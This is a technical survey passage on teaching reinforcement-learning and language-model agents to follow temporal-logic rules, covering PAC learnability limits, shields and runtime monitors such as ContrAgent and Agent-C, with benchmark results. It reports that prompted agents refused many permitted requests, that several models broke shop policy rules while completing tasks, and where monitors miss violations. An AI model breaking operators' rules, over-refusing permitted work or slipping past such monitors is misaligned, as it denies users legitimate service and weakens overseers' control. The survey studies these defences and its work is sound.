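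The experiments show that the method can work on small problems. With two guests and four deliveries, the robot learned to follow the rules in about a minute of simulation. However, the researchers chose the time limit for each task so that training would always find a compliant policy. The results therefore don't show how often training would fail under a fixed limit.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a stricter architecture, by Neufeld, in which the agent learns separate estimates of future reward and future violations. It first narrows its choice to the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks the one with the most expected reward. The reward for closing tickets therefore can't outweigh the violation of issuing an unapproved refund. But if every confirmation has even a tiny chance of getting lost, issuing a refund always adds to the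 expected violations, so the agent will refuse every refund.

### Following formulas that were not in training

Early systems trained a separate policy for each formula. Researchers now aim to train one policy that can follow formulas it has never seen. *SpecRLBench* tests this ability in 19 variants of navigation and robot-arm environments, where agents must reach some letters or coloured zones in a given order and avoid others. The table shows five methods in the coloured-zone environment. "Familiar" formulas come from the distribution used in training, and each figure is an average over five training runs with 100 trials each.

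| Method | What the policy receives | Success, familiar | Success, unseen | Violations, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | the part of the formula still to satisfy | 58% | 4% | 40% |
| GCRL-LTL | subgoals from a search of the automaton | 85% | 63% | 11% |
| RAD-embeddings | an encoding of the automaton | 92% | 69% | 15% |
| DeepLTL | a sequence of subgoals | 84% | 71% | 13% |
| GenZ-LTL | the current subgoal only | 98% | 96% | 1% |

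In the remaining trials the agent ran out of time. Successful runs on the unseen formulas also took about twice as many steps, and this extra length may explain the whole drop for DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL. An agent that succeeds 84% of the time would complete two such tasks in a row about 71% of the time, which is DeepLTL's score on unseen formulas. The same calculation gives GenZ-LTL's 96%. LTL2Action and RAD-embeddings scored far lower than this calculation gives, so the novelty of the formulas also seems to have hurt them.

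Agents had more trouble avoiding things for a long time. On formulas for infinite runs, agents trained with GCRL-LTL violated the safety part of the formula in up to 56% of trials, and those trained with DeepLTL did so in up to 37%. GenZ-LTL, the only one of the three methods that models safety constraints explicitly, kept the rate at or below 5%.

*Jaxolotl* (Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate, 2026) reimplements six methods in a single codebase to compare them fairly, and finds that GenZ-LTL leads but has two drawbacks. It needs a function, written for each environment, that reduces what the agent observes to what matters for the current subgoal. It also can't take later subgoals into account when it pursues the current one. Toro Icarte and colleagues had found the same weakness in a method that learned each stage of a task separately. Their agent fetched coffee from the nearest machine even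 when using another would have made the whole trip to the office shorter. The methods that do consider the whole task perform worse as the number of propositions grows, so none of the six both considers the whole task and handles many propositions well.

*SpecMAGIC* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2026) extends the subgoal approach to teams of agents. A central planner divides the formulas into subgoals and assigns them to the agents, which carry them out using learned policies. The researchers prove that the planner is sound, but the proof covers only the plan. Whether a robot reaches its zone without touching a forbidden one still depends on its learned policy.

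At a 96% success rate, one run in 25 still fails, and these environments are much simpler than a refund desk. The simulators also output which propositions are true at every step, so the benchmark doesn't test premise 1.

### Putting the formula into the training loss

Some policies learn from recorded runs without trying anything out themselves. Decision Transformers and Trajectory Transformers, for example, learn to continue a sequence of states, actions and rewards, much as a language model continues text. Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, add the formula to the quantity that training minimises:

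loss = α · (−log of the estimated probability of satisfaction) + (1 − α) · (error in predicting the recorded runs)

To estimate the probability, they sample sequences from the model and feed them to a softened automaton from *DeepDFA* (2026), which keeps a probability for each DFA state. If the automaton is in *owed* and the model gives a confirmation a probability of 0.7, the automaton then assigns 0.7 to *clear* and 0.3 to *owed*. If the sequence ends there, the formula's part of the loss is −log 0.7, about 0.36. Because this number changes smoothly with the model's outputs, ordinary training can reduce it.

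The experiments used a small grid world with bombs and goals, with three training runs per setting. Without the formula, the Decision Transformer hit a bomb every time, and values of α up to 0.4 changed nothing. At α = 0.6, the agent avoided the bombs but never reached a goal, which still satisfies G ¬bomb. At α = 0.8, it always avoided the bombs and reached a goal.

The Trajectory Transformer improved much less. Its satisfaction rate rose from 35% to 50% for avoiding bombs, and from 1.8% to 4.7% for avoiding bombs and also reaching a goal. Ansarifard and colleagues do not establish why. A Trajectory Transformer predicts states as well as actions, so training may have lowered the formula's part of the loss by making the model predict fewer bombs, without making the agent better at avoiding them.

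## What a learner can guarantee after finitely many trials

Q-learning on the combined process converges to an optimal policy if it can try every action in every state infinitely often. Real training stops, and the developer then wants to know how good the resulting policy is. When the environment's probabilities are unknown, the usual aim is to guarantee that the policy is probably close to optimal. For many temporal formulas, including some as simple as F approve, no learning algorithm can guarantee even this in every environment.

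### Probably approximately correct

The standard guarantee of this kind goes by the name "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The developer picks an error ε and a failure probability δ. Let V(π) be the probability that policy π satisfies the formula, and V* the highest probability that any policy can achieve. A learning algorithm is PAC for the formula if, after some number N of trials, it outputs a policy π such that

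P(V(π) ≥ V* − ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

A trial is one step in the environment, and the learner can return to the start at any time. P accounts for randomness during training, and V accounts for randomness when the policy is in use. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, training has at least a 95% chance of producing a policy within one percentage point of the best. A PAC guarantee doesn't ensure that the agent usually satisfies its formula, because if the best policy satisfies it in only 40% of runs, a policy that satisfies it in 39% is good enough.

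N may depend on ε, δ, the formula, and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because the learner doesn't know them and the developer has to know when to stop. Algorithms that meet this standard have long existed for discounted rewards and for rewards over a fixed number of steps.

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) identifies which LTL formulas allow such a guarantee. A formula is finitary if there is a horizon H such that any two infinite traces with the same first H steps either both satisfy it or both violate it. "No refund in the first 100 steps" is finitary. F approve and G ¬refund are not, because the first approval or refund can come after any given horizon. The paper proves that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable in every environment if and only if it is finitary. Most of the formulas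 that people write as safety rules are not finitary, so they are not PAC-learnable in every environment.

### Two environments that look alike

The proof uses two environments that a learner cannot tell apart in time. Suppose the refund agent can ask its supervisor for approval by email or by chat, and its goal is F approve. In the first environment, each email has a small probability p of bringing an approval, and each chat message has the same probability of making the supervisor close the case permanently. In the second, the channels swap roles. In both, most messages get no reply, and the agent can ask again.

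An agent that always uses the right channel eventually gets its approval with probability 1, while one that always uses the wrong channel never gets it. A single reply of either kind reveals which environment the agent is in. Until a reply arrives, training looks the same in both, so the learner can only guess. Mixing the channels doesn't help, because any policy's success probabilities in the two environments add up to 1. If ε is below one half, no policy is within ε of optimal in both.

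With p = 0.00001 and 10,000 trials, the chance of never seeing a reply is (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 0.90. A learner that has seen nothing is wrong at least half the time in one of the environments, so there its overall chance of failure is at least 0.45. In general, a learner that works in both environments needs

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

| Chance of a reply per step (p) | Chance that 10,000 trials show no reply | Trials needed for 95% confidence |
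|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | practically 0 | 22 |
| 0.001 | 0.00005 | about 2,300 |
| 0.00001 | 0.90 | about 230,000 |
| 0.0000001 | 0.999 | about 23 million |

N trials are too few if p is small enough, whatever N the developer chooses. A simulator that can start from any state does not help. The same two environments also rule out a guarantee for G ¬closed, the rule that the supervisor never closes the case.

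To extend the result to every other formula that isn't finitary, Yang and colleagues show that each has a trace that loops for ever without any finite number of rounds settling whether the formula is satisfied. For example, looping for ever may satisfy the formula, although after any number of rounds the trace could still leave the loop and violate it. For other formulas, looping for ever is the violation and leaving can satisfy the formula. They then build a pair of environments in which the agent stays in that loop and leaves it only with probability p. Alur and colleagues had shown at about the same time that one safety formula is unlearnable, and the theorem from Yang and colleagues establishes this for every formula that isn't finitary.

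### How a horizon rescues the guarantee

Now suppose the approval has to arrive within 100 steps. With p = 0.00001, even the right channel succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100, which is about 0.001. A learner that picks the wrong channel lowers its success probability by at most that much, so if the developer asked for ε = 0.01, any policy is good enough.

Larger values of p are no problem either. For a wrong guess to cost more than 0.01 over 100 steps, p has to be above roughly 0.0001, and then about 23,000 trials are enough for 95% confidence in these two environments. A rare transition either matters little within the horizon or shows up during training. For finitary formulas in general, Yang and colleagues derive a sufficient number of trials from a known algorithm for rewards over H steps. Leaving out logarithmic factors in the other quantities, it grows as

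(S·A·H³/ε² + S²·A·H⁴/ε) · log(1/δ),

where S is the number of states in the combined process and A the number of actions. No transition probability appears in it. S does include the states of the formula's automaton, though, and there can be doubly exponentially many of those.

The finite-horizon guarantee applies to a single run of at most H steps. If the rule G ¬closed is cut off after 100 steps, an agent on the wrong channel satisfies it with probability 99.9%, which counts as near-optimal. But if the shop uses that agent for 1,000 separate cases, there is a 63% chance that the supervisor closes at least one. A developer who cares about the whole year's cases should choose ε small enough to cover them all or treat them as one long run.

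### Finite is not the same as bounded

LTLf goals escape the theorem only if a horizon is fixed in advance. Every LTLf run ends, but that doesn't put a limit on its length. For example, with p = 0.00001, an agent that uses the right channel and stops when it has its approval completes its run with probability 1. The run takes 100,000 steps on average, and no number of steps is certain to be enough.

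Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications* that an LTLf goal amounts to a reachability goal: the agent has to get the combined process into an accepting state, and can then stop. Every finitary goal is also a reachability goal, but not every reachability goal is finitary, and reachability goals in general are not PAC-learnable. Some LTLf goals are still PAC-learnable for trivial reasons. The confirmation rule, for instance, is easy to learn if the agent may stop at once, but F approve is not PAC-learnable.

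The terminology makes it easy to mistake LTLf goals for finite-horizon ones. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) calls LTLf goals "finite-horizon" in the same sentence that reduces them to reachability, which has no horizon. A step limit makes an LTLf goal finitary, but only if the limit is part of the goal. If a simulator stops every training run at 1,000 steps but the deployed agent may run for longer, the limit applies only to training, not to the task.

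### Knowing something about the environment

Developers who can't accept a horizon can still get a PAC guarantee if they know something more, such as a lower bound p_min on every nonzero transition probability. If an action could lead out of some set of states, and p_min is 0.001, then 4,603 tries of that action reveal the way out with probability 99%. In the two-channel example, developers who know p_min know which row of the table applies.

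This is an assumption about the environment, so the training algorithm reintroduces premise 2. It is also hard to defend, because people have the least data about the rarest events. Nobody can be very confident that everything a supervisor might do has a probability of either zero or at least one in a thousand.

*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) uses a different quantity, the ε-recurrence time T. Under every policy that depends only on the current state, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run enters a set of states that it will never leave and visits each of them twice within T steps. Those steps are then enough to show how the run will behave forever. The algorithm treats any action tried fewer than k times as if it led directly to success, so the policy that looks best keeps exploring. Training ends when the policy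 can no longer reach an insufficiently tried action within T steps. The resulting policy is within 6ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ, and the number of trials is polynomial in T and the other parameters.

Their small grid world shows how conservative such guarantees are. A robot has to keep visiting two cells without falling into a trap. The combined process has only 12 states, and T is 19. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the algorithm is guaranteed, with 90% confidence, to find a policy within 30 percentage points of the best. For that guarantee, the formula for k requires about 71 million tries of every action in every state. Training took 40 minutes, and every policy the researchers saw the algorithm produce was optimal. A developer who didn't know T could bound it from p_min, which is 0.2 here, but the general bound is more than 20 billion steps instead of 19.

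Svoboda and colleagues let the developer choose a number ℓ without knowing anything about the environment. It limits a policy's expected conditional distance, which is roughly the average number of steps that successful runs take. The learner then guarantees a policy close to the best of those within the limit, but the best policy within the limit may be much worse than the best overall. If the only reliable way to get an approval takes 100,000 steps on average and the developer sets ℓ to 200, the learner can meet its guarantee with a policy that rarely gets an approval.

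A limit on this distance helps because it restores a finite horizon. According to *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis, 2026), if successful runs take L steps on average, cutting every run off after L/ε steps lowers the success probability by at most ε. For L = 200 and ε = 0.01, the cutoff is 20,000 steps. But the distance can be enormous. Svoboda and colleagues describe a task in several stages where any failure sends the agent back to the start. With ten stages and a 10% chance of success at each, a successful run takes more than ten billion steps on average. They also prove that the amount of experience any learner needs grows at least in proportion to the distance.

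Asadi and colleagues extend the method to two opposing players who learn together without sharing what they see. The number of trials is again polynomial, which counts as tractable in this field. For ten states, two actions, L = 100 and ε = 0.1, their bound exceeds 10²⁷ trials before constant factors are included. This is only an upper bound, but it is too large to use in planning a training run.

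### Changing the objective

Another way out is to stop maximising the probability of satisfaction and learn something smoother. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, give a general condition for when this works. Suppose an objective assigns a score to every infinite run. It is uniformly continuous if, for each ε, there is a horizon H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. Every such objective is PAC-learnable, because the learner can ignore everything after step H. (The condition is sufficient but not necessary.)

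A formula gives each run a score of 0 or 1, so two scores within one half of each other must be equal. Only finitary formulas therefore meet the condition. Discounted objectives also meet it. For example, if the agent earns a single reward of 1 on success and the discount factor is 0.99, whatever happens after 459 steps is worth less than 0.01.

The condition covers discounted reward machines and several methods that replace an LTL formula with a discounted objective and recover the formula as the discount factors approach 1. At any fixed setting of these factors, a learner can get a PAC guarantee for the discounted objective. Some of these methods also have a setting that yields the best policy for the formula, but that setting depends on the transition probabilities, as in the choice between the chat message and the letter. If a developer chooses a bad setting, the guarantee is still valid,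 but it applies to the discounted objective and not to the formula.

### Right in the end, at an unknown time

A learner that never stops can do better. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, start from the fact that PAC learning works when p_min is known, and have the learner guess it. Training proceeds in stages. In stage k, the algorithm assumes that p_min is at least 1/2ᵏ and runs enough simulations to get within 1/2ᵏ of the best policy, with a failure probability of 1/2ᵏ, provided that the guess is right. The argument then has three steps:

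1. The guesses keep shrinking, so from some stage on they are all correct and each stage has a valid PAC guarantee.
2. There are finitely many policies that always choose the same action in the same state, so there is a gap between the best success probability among them and the next best. Once the permitted error is smaller than this gap, a near-optimal policy has to be exactly optimal.
3. The failure probabilities add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail.

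From some point on, the algorithm outputs only optimal policies. This is stronger than ordinary convergence, which allows the policies to keep improving for ever without any of them being optimal. But the learner can't tell when it has reached that point. In the two-channel example with p = 0.00001, the guess first becomes correct at stage 17. At stage 10 the algorithm assumes that nothing possible has a probability below 1/1,024, so it may well conclude that neither channel ever brings a reply, and it can't tell from its data that this is wrong.

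The paper's summary slightly overstates the result by placing the change at a fixed stage, which someone who knew the environment could calculate. By the paper's theorem, each later stage k can still fail with probability 1/2ᵏ, so the last failure comes at a random time. The difference is small in practice, because from stage 17 on, the chance of any further failure is at most one in 65,536.

This method stores an estimate for every combination of state, action and next state. Chang and Bansal use a method much closer to ordinary Q-learning. They remove the discount factor, fix the value of target states at 1 and of failed end states at 0, and prove that the estimates converge with probability 1. The proof assumes that every policy eventually reaches an end state, which excludes the agent that waits for ever in *owed*. Each region where the agent could remain for ever must therefore first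 be merged into a single state. On standard benchmarks, a variant that updates its estimates backwards from the end of each run needed orders of magnitude fewer samples than the earlier method.

They consider a guarantee in the limit close to the best possible here. It doesn't determine when to stop, and their pseudocode can easily stop too early. The program stops once a run has changed no estimate by more than a small threshold. All the estimates start at 0, so if the first run ends in failure, nothing changes and the program stops without learning anything. The theorem still holds because it concerns a learner that never stops.

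### Worst cases and ordinary ones

The impossibility theorem shows that no number of trials is enough in every environment, but in any particular environment some number may well be enough, and it may be small. The experiments that accompanied the theorem fit this reading. Yang and colleagues ran 15 combinations of reward scheme and learning algorithm on the two-action example, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The algorithms learned within 100,000 steps, although smaller values of p required many more samples.

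Palasamudram and colleagues tested their staged algorithm on nine standard benchmarks, and the policies typically stopped improving at stage 2. On one of these, a version of the dining philosophers problem, the algorithm's upper and lower bounds on the success probability began to close only around stage 16. So it had found an optimal policy long before it could show that the policy was optimal. (One of the nine is no evidence either way. On the Zeroconf benchmark the best achievable probability is 0, so every policy is optimal.)

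These results are a good reason to expect learners to do better than the worst case. They are weaker evidence about deployment, where a mail server may fail once in 100,000 steps and no benchmark includes that failure. Environments like the pair in the proof are not especially unusual, since they need only one rare event with lasting consequences and a choice that affects its outcome.

The theorem doesn't rule out testing a policy after training. A PAC guarantee compares the policy with the best possible one, whereas a developer may only want to know how often *this* policy satisfies the formula. For F approve, test runs can answer that even if the goal has no horizon, because later steps can't undo an approval. If 9,700 of 10,000 independent test runs get an approval before the tester stops them, the true probability is at least 95.7%, with 95% confidence, as long as the test environment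 matches the real one. The same method fails for G ¬refund, because a test run without a refund shows only that none has happened yet. Without further assumptions, such runs bound the risk of a refund only up to the step where testing stopped.

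## Monitors that check an agent while it runs

A language model's weights define a strategy that is far too large and irregular for a verifier to analyse. A developer can instead put a monitor between the agent and its tools. The monitor is a program that reads the run as it happens and reports or blocks violations. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, recommends complementing proofs with monitoring in systems that contain a language model, because verifying such a system as a whole is currently impractical.

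Premise 3 then becomes a claim about the agent and the monitor together. For some formulas, a developer can prove it without knowing anything about the agent.

### Four verdicts on an unfinished run

A finished trace either satisfies a formula or violates it. For a run that is still going, the monitor also has to consider what could come next. De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, define four verdicts. Let π be the trace so far, and let ππ′ be the same trace continued by some further steps π′. Then a formula φ is

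- permanently satisfied if π satisfies φ and so does every ππ′
- currently satisfied if π satisfies φ but some ππ′ violates it
- currently violated if π violates φ but some ππ′ satisfies it
- permanently violated if π violates φ and so does every ππ′.

Exactly one of these holds at any moment. Here are the verdicts for the refund agent's two rules on a run that goes well and on one that starts with an idle step and an unapproved refund:

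| Run so far | Approval rule | Confirmation rule |
|---|---|---|
| {approve} | permanently satisfied | currently satisfied |
| {approve}, {refund} | permanently satisfied | currently violated |
| {approve}, {refund}, {confirm} | permanently satisfied | currently satisfied |
| { } | currently satisfied | currently satisfied |
| { }, {refund} | permanently violated | currently violated |
| { }, {refund}, {confirm} | permanently violated | currently satisfied |

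The monitor can read the verdict off the state of the formula's DFA. An accepting state means "permanently satisfied" if the DFA can reach only accepting states from it, and "currently satisfied" otherwise. A non-accepting state means "permanently violated" if the DFA can reach no accepting state from it, and "currently violated" otherwise. A program can label every state in this way before the run begins, so checking a step takes one look-up. (The paper's printed test for "currently violated" requires that every reachable state be non-accepting and also that some reachable state be accepting, which is impossible. Only the latter condition belongs there.)

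Monitoring each rule separately can miss a violation that two rules cause together. Suppose the shop adds a rule that the agent sends no confirmations after it closes a case, G(close → G ¬confirm), and the run so far is {approve}, {refund}, {close}. The confirmation rule is currently violated but could still be satisfied, and the new rule is currently satisfied. But no continuation satisfies both, because the agent still has to send a confirmation and the new rule forbids it. A monitor for the conjunction of the rules reports a permanent violation as soon as the agent closes the case, while separate monitors report none until the run ends or the agent breaks the new rule. De Giacomo and colleagues give the example of a customer who pays for a registration, which entitles them to a ticket, and then cancels, which rules the ticket out. Early detection requires a larger automaton, since the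 DFA for a conjunction can have as many states as the product of the separate DFAs' state counts.

A rule can also refer to the verdict on another rule. For example, a shop might require the agent to alert its supervisor when the approval rule is permanently violated. De Giacomo and colleagues call this a compensation constraint and show how to monitor it with the same automata.

### What blocking can and cannot enforce

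A monitor can enforce the approval rule if it sees every tool call before it executes and refuses any call that would permanently violate a rule. An agent can break the approval rule only by issuing a refund before any approval, and the monitor refuses that call whether the agent is careful, confused or malicious. The same method enforces any safety property that only the agent's own calls can violate. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) traces the method to Fred Schneider's work in 2000 on enforcing security policies by halting a program at its first forbidden action.

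Blocking can't enforce the confirmation rule, because the violation is a missing call. After a refund, the rule is currently violated and stays that way until the confirmation is sent, so there is no later step that breaks the rule and could be blocked. The monitor could keep the run from ending, but the agent may then wait indefinitely. It could block every call except the confirmation, but the agent may make no call at all. Blocking the refund itself would guarantee the rule, but then the agent couldn't issue refunds. The monitor could send the confirmation itself if a standard letter is enough, but that moves this part of the job from the agent to ordinary software.

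In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) therefore check "eventually" rules only after a run ends. For the rules that a monitor can enforce, they compared two responses to a forbidden call. One blocks the call and warns the agent, but lets the call through if the agent repeats it unchanged. The other also blocks the call, and ends the run after three violations of the same rule. They tested seven open-weight models on invented procedures made of simple arithmetic tools, and scored each run by the weighted share of rules it followed.

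Without a monitor, the models averaged about 76%. Blocking with a warning raised the average to 85%, with gains for five of the seven models. Ending the run lowered it to 75%, since an agent can't correct its mistakes after its run is over. Elkoussy and Perez write that ending the run was the worst option for four models, but by their printed scores it was the worst for three. Aborted runs did no damage in these experiments, but they point out that one might in a real transaction. For example, if a monitor ends the refund agent's run between the refund and the confirmation, the monitor itself causes a violation of the confirmation rule.

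### Shields

Refusing the call that breaks a rule can also be too late if the environment is already about to break it. In the overdraft example, the agent queues a payment of €80 that the account can't cover, and the bank settles it at midnight. A monitor that has only the DFA for G ¬overdrawn reports "currently satisfied" until midnight, because the DFA doesn't model the bank and so still allows for runs in which the balance always stays positive.

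A shield is a monitor with a model of the environment. It blocks any action that would lead to a state where the agent can no longer avoid a violation. In game-theoretic terms, it keeps the run inside the agent's winning region. To block the €80 payment, a shield needs a model of the balance, the queue and the midnight settlement, but the model can leave out anything irrelevant to the rule, such as what customers say.

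In an uncertain environment, hardly any action is perfectly safe, so the developer usually sets a limit p on the probability of a violation. The shield then needs the transition probabilities that bear on the rule, and most earlier methods assumed that somebody knew them. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield from samples instead:

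1. In a simulator, try every action in every state many times, and compute a confidence interval for each transition probability.
2. For every state of the combined process, compute an upper bound on the risk of a violation, assuming that the agent does its best to avoid one and that the probabilities take the worst values in their intervals.
3. Give the agent a risk budget of p at the start. With each action, the agent also divides its budget among the possible next states, giving each at least the bound from step 2. The shield allows the action only if the average of these new budgets, again under the worst probabilities, is no more than the current budget.

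For example, suppose p is 2%, and an express payment occasionally goes out twice and overdraws the account. In 1,000 simulated payments this happened five times. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.16% to 1.16%. An overdrawn account uses up the whole budget of 1, so the budget b that remains after a successful payment has to satisfy

0.0116 × 1 + 0.9884 × b ≤ 0.02,

which gives b ≤ 0.85%. That is less than 1.16%, so the shield won't let the agent go ahead with a second express payment. (The agent may still leave the second payment to a weighted coin toss, because the shield restricts the probabilities with which it acts.)

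A shield that treated the observed rate of 0.5% as the true rate would allow four payments, since 1 − 0.995⁴ is just under 2%. If the true rate is 1%, those four payments carry a risk of 3.9%, almost double the 2% limit.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if the true probabilities lie in the intervals, every policy that the shield allows keeps the risk at or below p. This holds during and after training, which is an advantage over rewarding good behaviour. If the bounds in step 2 are exact, the shield also allows every policy that would be safe for all the probabilities in the intervals. The guarantee has the same confidence level as the intervals, which was 95% in the experiments.

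The experiments used three small environments, including a version of Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. Shields built from point estimates often missed the safety threshold when there were few samples. The robust shields met it, but sometimes one couldn't be built because too few samples made the intervals so wide that no policy was provably safe. Each safety figure comes from only 15 test episodes in each of three training runs, which is too few to measure a small risk. The theorem is therefore better evidence for the robust shields than the measurements.

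Premise 2 applies here in two ways. The developer must either know which transitions exist or assume a minimum probability for all of them, as with some of the PAC learning algorithms. The samples must also come from a simulator that behaves like the real environment, because collecting them in the real one would mean taking the actions that the shield is supposed to prevent.

A shop could reasonably model its payments ledger well enough to build a shield for it, but nobody has a comparable model of the shop's customers. Monitors for language-model agents therefore mostly check tool calls against rules, without modeling the environment.

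### ContrAgent

ContrAgent, a system that Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo published in September 2026, is a recent and fairly complete example. Two of the three work at Sponsio Labs, a company whose open-source monitor was the starting point for ContrAgent's code, so they have an interest in good results.

ContrAgent turns an agent's session into a trace with one step per action. Its atomic propositions are simple tests that need no language model, such as whether the agent called a given tool, whether an argument matches a pattern, whether the caller has a permission, or whether a running total is below a limit. ContrAgent adds a tool's result to the record of the call instead of starting a new step, so "next" always refers to the agent's next action.

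Each rule is a contract with an assumption A about the environment and a guarantee G that the agent must keep, both written in LTLf. For refunds, the assumption might be that the authorisation service returns valid information, and the guarantee that no refund comes before approval or exceeds $42. If the assumption becomes permanently violated, breaches of the guarantee no longer count against the agent, just as the implication A → G is true whenever A is false.

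During a run, ContrAgent handles a proposed call as follows:

1. It evaluates the propositions on the call, before the tool executes.
2. It advances the automata for the assumption and the guarantee of every contract.
3. If a guarantee would become permanently violated, it refuses the call, removes it from the trace, and sends the agent a short explanation, such as that it must check the refund policy first.
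4. Otherwise the tool executes, and ContrAgent checks the result before passing it on. It can withhold a result that violates an assumption, though this doesn't undo whatever the tool has done.

If a rule requires a particular next action, ContrAgent tells the agent to take it and rejects any other action. If a rule only requires something to happen eventually, such as "every refund eventually gets a confirmation", ContrAgent reminds the agent of anything outstanding at the end of the session and records a failure if the agent still doesn't act.

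ContrAgent stores only the current remainder of each formula and updates it after each step, instead of building the complete DFAs. A check typically takes a fraction of a millisecond, but ContrAgent can detect a permanent violation late. The remainder F confirm ∧ G ¬confirm, for instance, is impossible to satisfy, but ContrAgent reports a violation only once it has simplified the remainder to "false".

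ContrAgent also checks contracts one at a time, so it can miss dead ends like the one that arises when the agent closes a case while a confirmation is outstanding. Before deployment, it tests whether some trace satisfies all the contracts, but the refund agent's rules would pass that test because they conflict only after certain histories.

### Procedures in the prompt and procedures in the monitor

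Xiao and colleagues tested enforcement on SOPBench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests for a bank, a hotel, a library and four other organisations, each with its own standard operating procedure. The procedure permits some of the requests and forbids others. *Success* is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completes, and *safety* is the share of forbidden tasks in which the forbidden thing doesn't happen. The agent was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025, with 40 tasks for each organisation. These are the averages:

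| How the agent gets the rules | Success | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 91% | 32% |
| In its prompt | 64% | 94% |
| From a second language model that judges every call | 24% | 98% |
| From contracts | 90% | 98% |

Nobody had told that agent the rules, which makes the 32% less alarming. A more informative comparison is with an agent that had the procedure in its prompt. It mostly obeyed the procedure, but also refused many requests that the procedure allows, and this got worse as procedures grew. For procedures with more than nine constraints, its success rate fell to 18%, while the agent with contracts completed every permitted task. For procedures with one or two constraints, prompting succeeded more often than contracts, 87% against 78%, and both approaches were perfectly safe. A shop with two simple rules may not need a monitor to get good behaviour on average, but it would still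 need one for a guarantee.

With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, safety fell from 94% to 45% with prompting but stayed at 98% with the contracts, because the refusals don't depend on the model. Success fell from 90% to 68% because it does depend on the model.

Models may still have trouble following long prompts, although they have improved a great deal since 2025 and are probably better at it now. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the models that Elkoussy and Perez tested in 2026, gave the right answer in 94% of unmonitored runs but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order of its tool calls.

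A bigger reservation is that the contracts come from the benchmark's own structured statement of each procedure. The experiment therefore tests whether a monitor can enforce already precise rules, but not whether an ordinary policy document can be turned into such rules.

Even with this advantage, the contracts have gaps. When Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded runs in which various models had done something forbidden, the contracts caught only about 75% of them. Correcting the most influential proposition by hand raised this by just 0.3 percentage points, so labelling errors were not the cause. They conclude that the contracts don't cover everything the procedures forbid. This is hard to reconcile with 98% safety in the live test, especially since the contracts caught only 55% of the recorded runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash itself. Perhaps the recorded agents made mostly subtle mistakes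 because they had the procedures in their prompts, while the live agent, which didn't, made obvious ones that are easy to block.

False alarms were rare. For 19 of the 23 models in the replay, the contracts objected to fewer than 1% of the safe runs.

### Tasks completed by breaking the rules

The same automata can score runs after the fact. Xiao and colleagues applied them to recorded runs from τ²-bench, where agents serve simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a telephone company under a written policy. The benchmark itself looks only at whether the database is right at the end. Each agent attempts each task four times, which makes it possible to ask how often it succeeds every time, and how often it also keeps every rule every time. The table gives the results for Claude 3.7:

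| Domain | Right result in all four attempts | ... and no rule broken | ... ignoring one rule about turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 60% | 0% | 59% |
| Airline | 36% | 0% | 26% |
| Telecom | 25% | 0% | 19% |

The zeros come mostly from a single rule. All three policies forbid the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn. Claude 3.7 did this in 97% to 99% of its successful runs, though a shop might not care about that violation. Without that rule, the gap almost disappears in retail but remains noticeable for the airline and the telephone company.

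Other models broke rules that sound more important. In the telecom domain, o4-mini often acted before looking up the customer's data usage, and its score fell from 26% to 12% when the rules counted toward the score. GPT-4.1's score fell from 40% to 28% in the airline domain. These models all date from the first half of 2025, so the figures are weak evidence of how often today's models break rules, but they show that checking the final database misses violations that a simple automaton finds.

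The real gap may be wider than the one in the table. The contracts cover only the 37 policy rules that a program can check from the names, arguments and order of the tool calls. They omit rules that depend on facts in the company's database, so a run that broke one of those would still count as clean.

In another test, ContrAgent checked 571 recorded runs labeled safe or unsafe in the R-Judge benchmark. It flagged 87% of the unsafe runs, and 97% of the runs it flagged were unsafe. The unsafe runs it missed involved harm that depended on meaning, which a check of tool calls can't detect.

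### Agent-C and its 100%

Kamath and colleagues make a stronger claim for their own monitor, Agent-C. They report that agents running under it followed the rules in 100% of tasks, and they prove a theorem to support this.

Agent-C translates the rules and the trace so far into first-order logic. Before each tool call, it uses a solver to check whether some continuation of the trace that starts with that call satisfies the rules. If none does, the call would leave the rules permanently violated, so Agent-C refuses it. It also discards the call if the solver finds no answer within two minutes. With an open-weight model, Agent-C can intervene while the model is still writing the call and back up to the last acceptable point. With a commercial model, whose internal probabilities the provider keeps private, it rejects the whole call and requests another.

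Unlike ContrAgent's simplest tests, its rules can refer to the state of the database, as the shop's refund policy requires.

Kamath and colleagues tested it on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. A task counts as completed here only if the agent also kept the rules:

| Model and domain | Rules kept: alone | Rules kept: with Agent-C | Task completed: alone | Task completed: with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
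| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93% | 100% | 77% | 80% |
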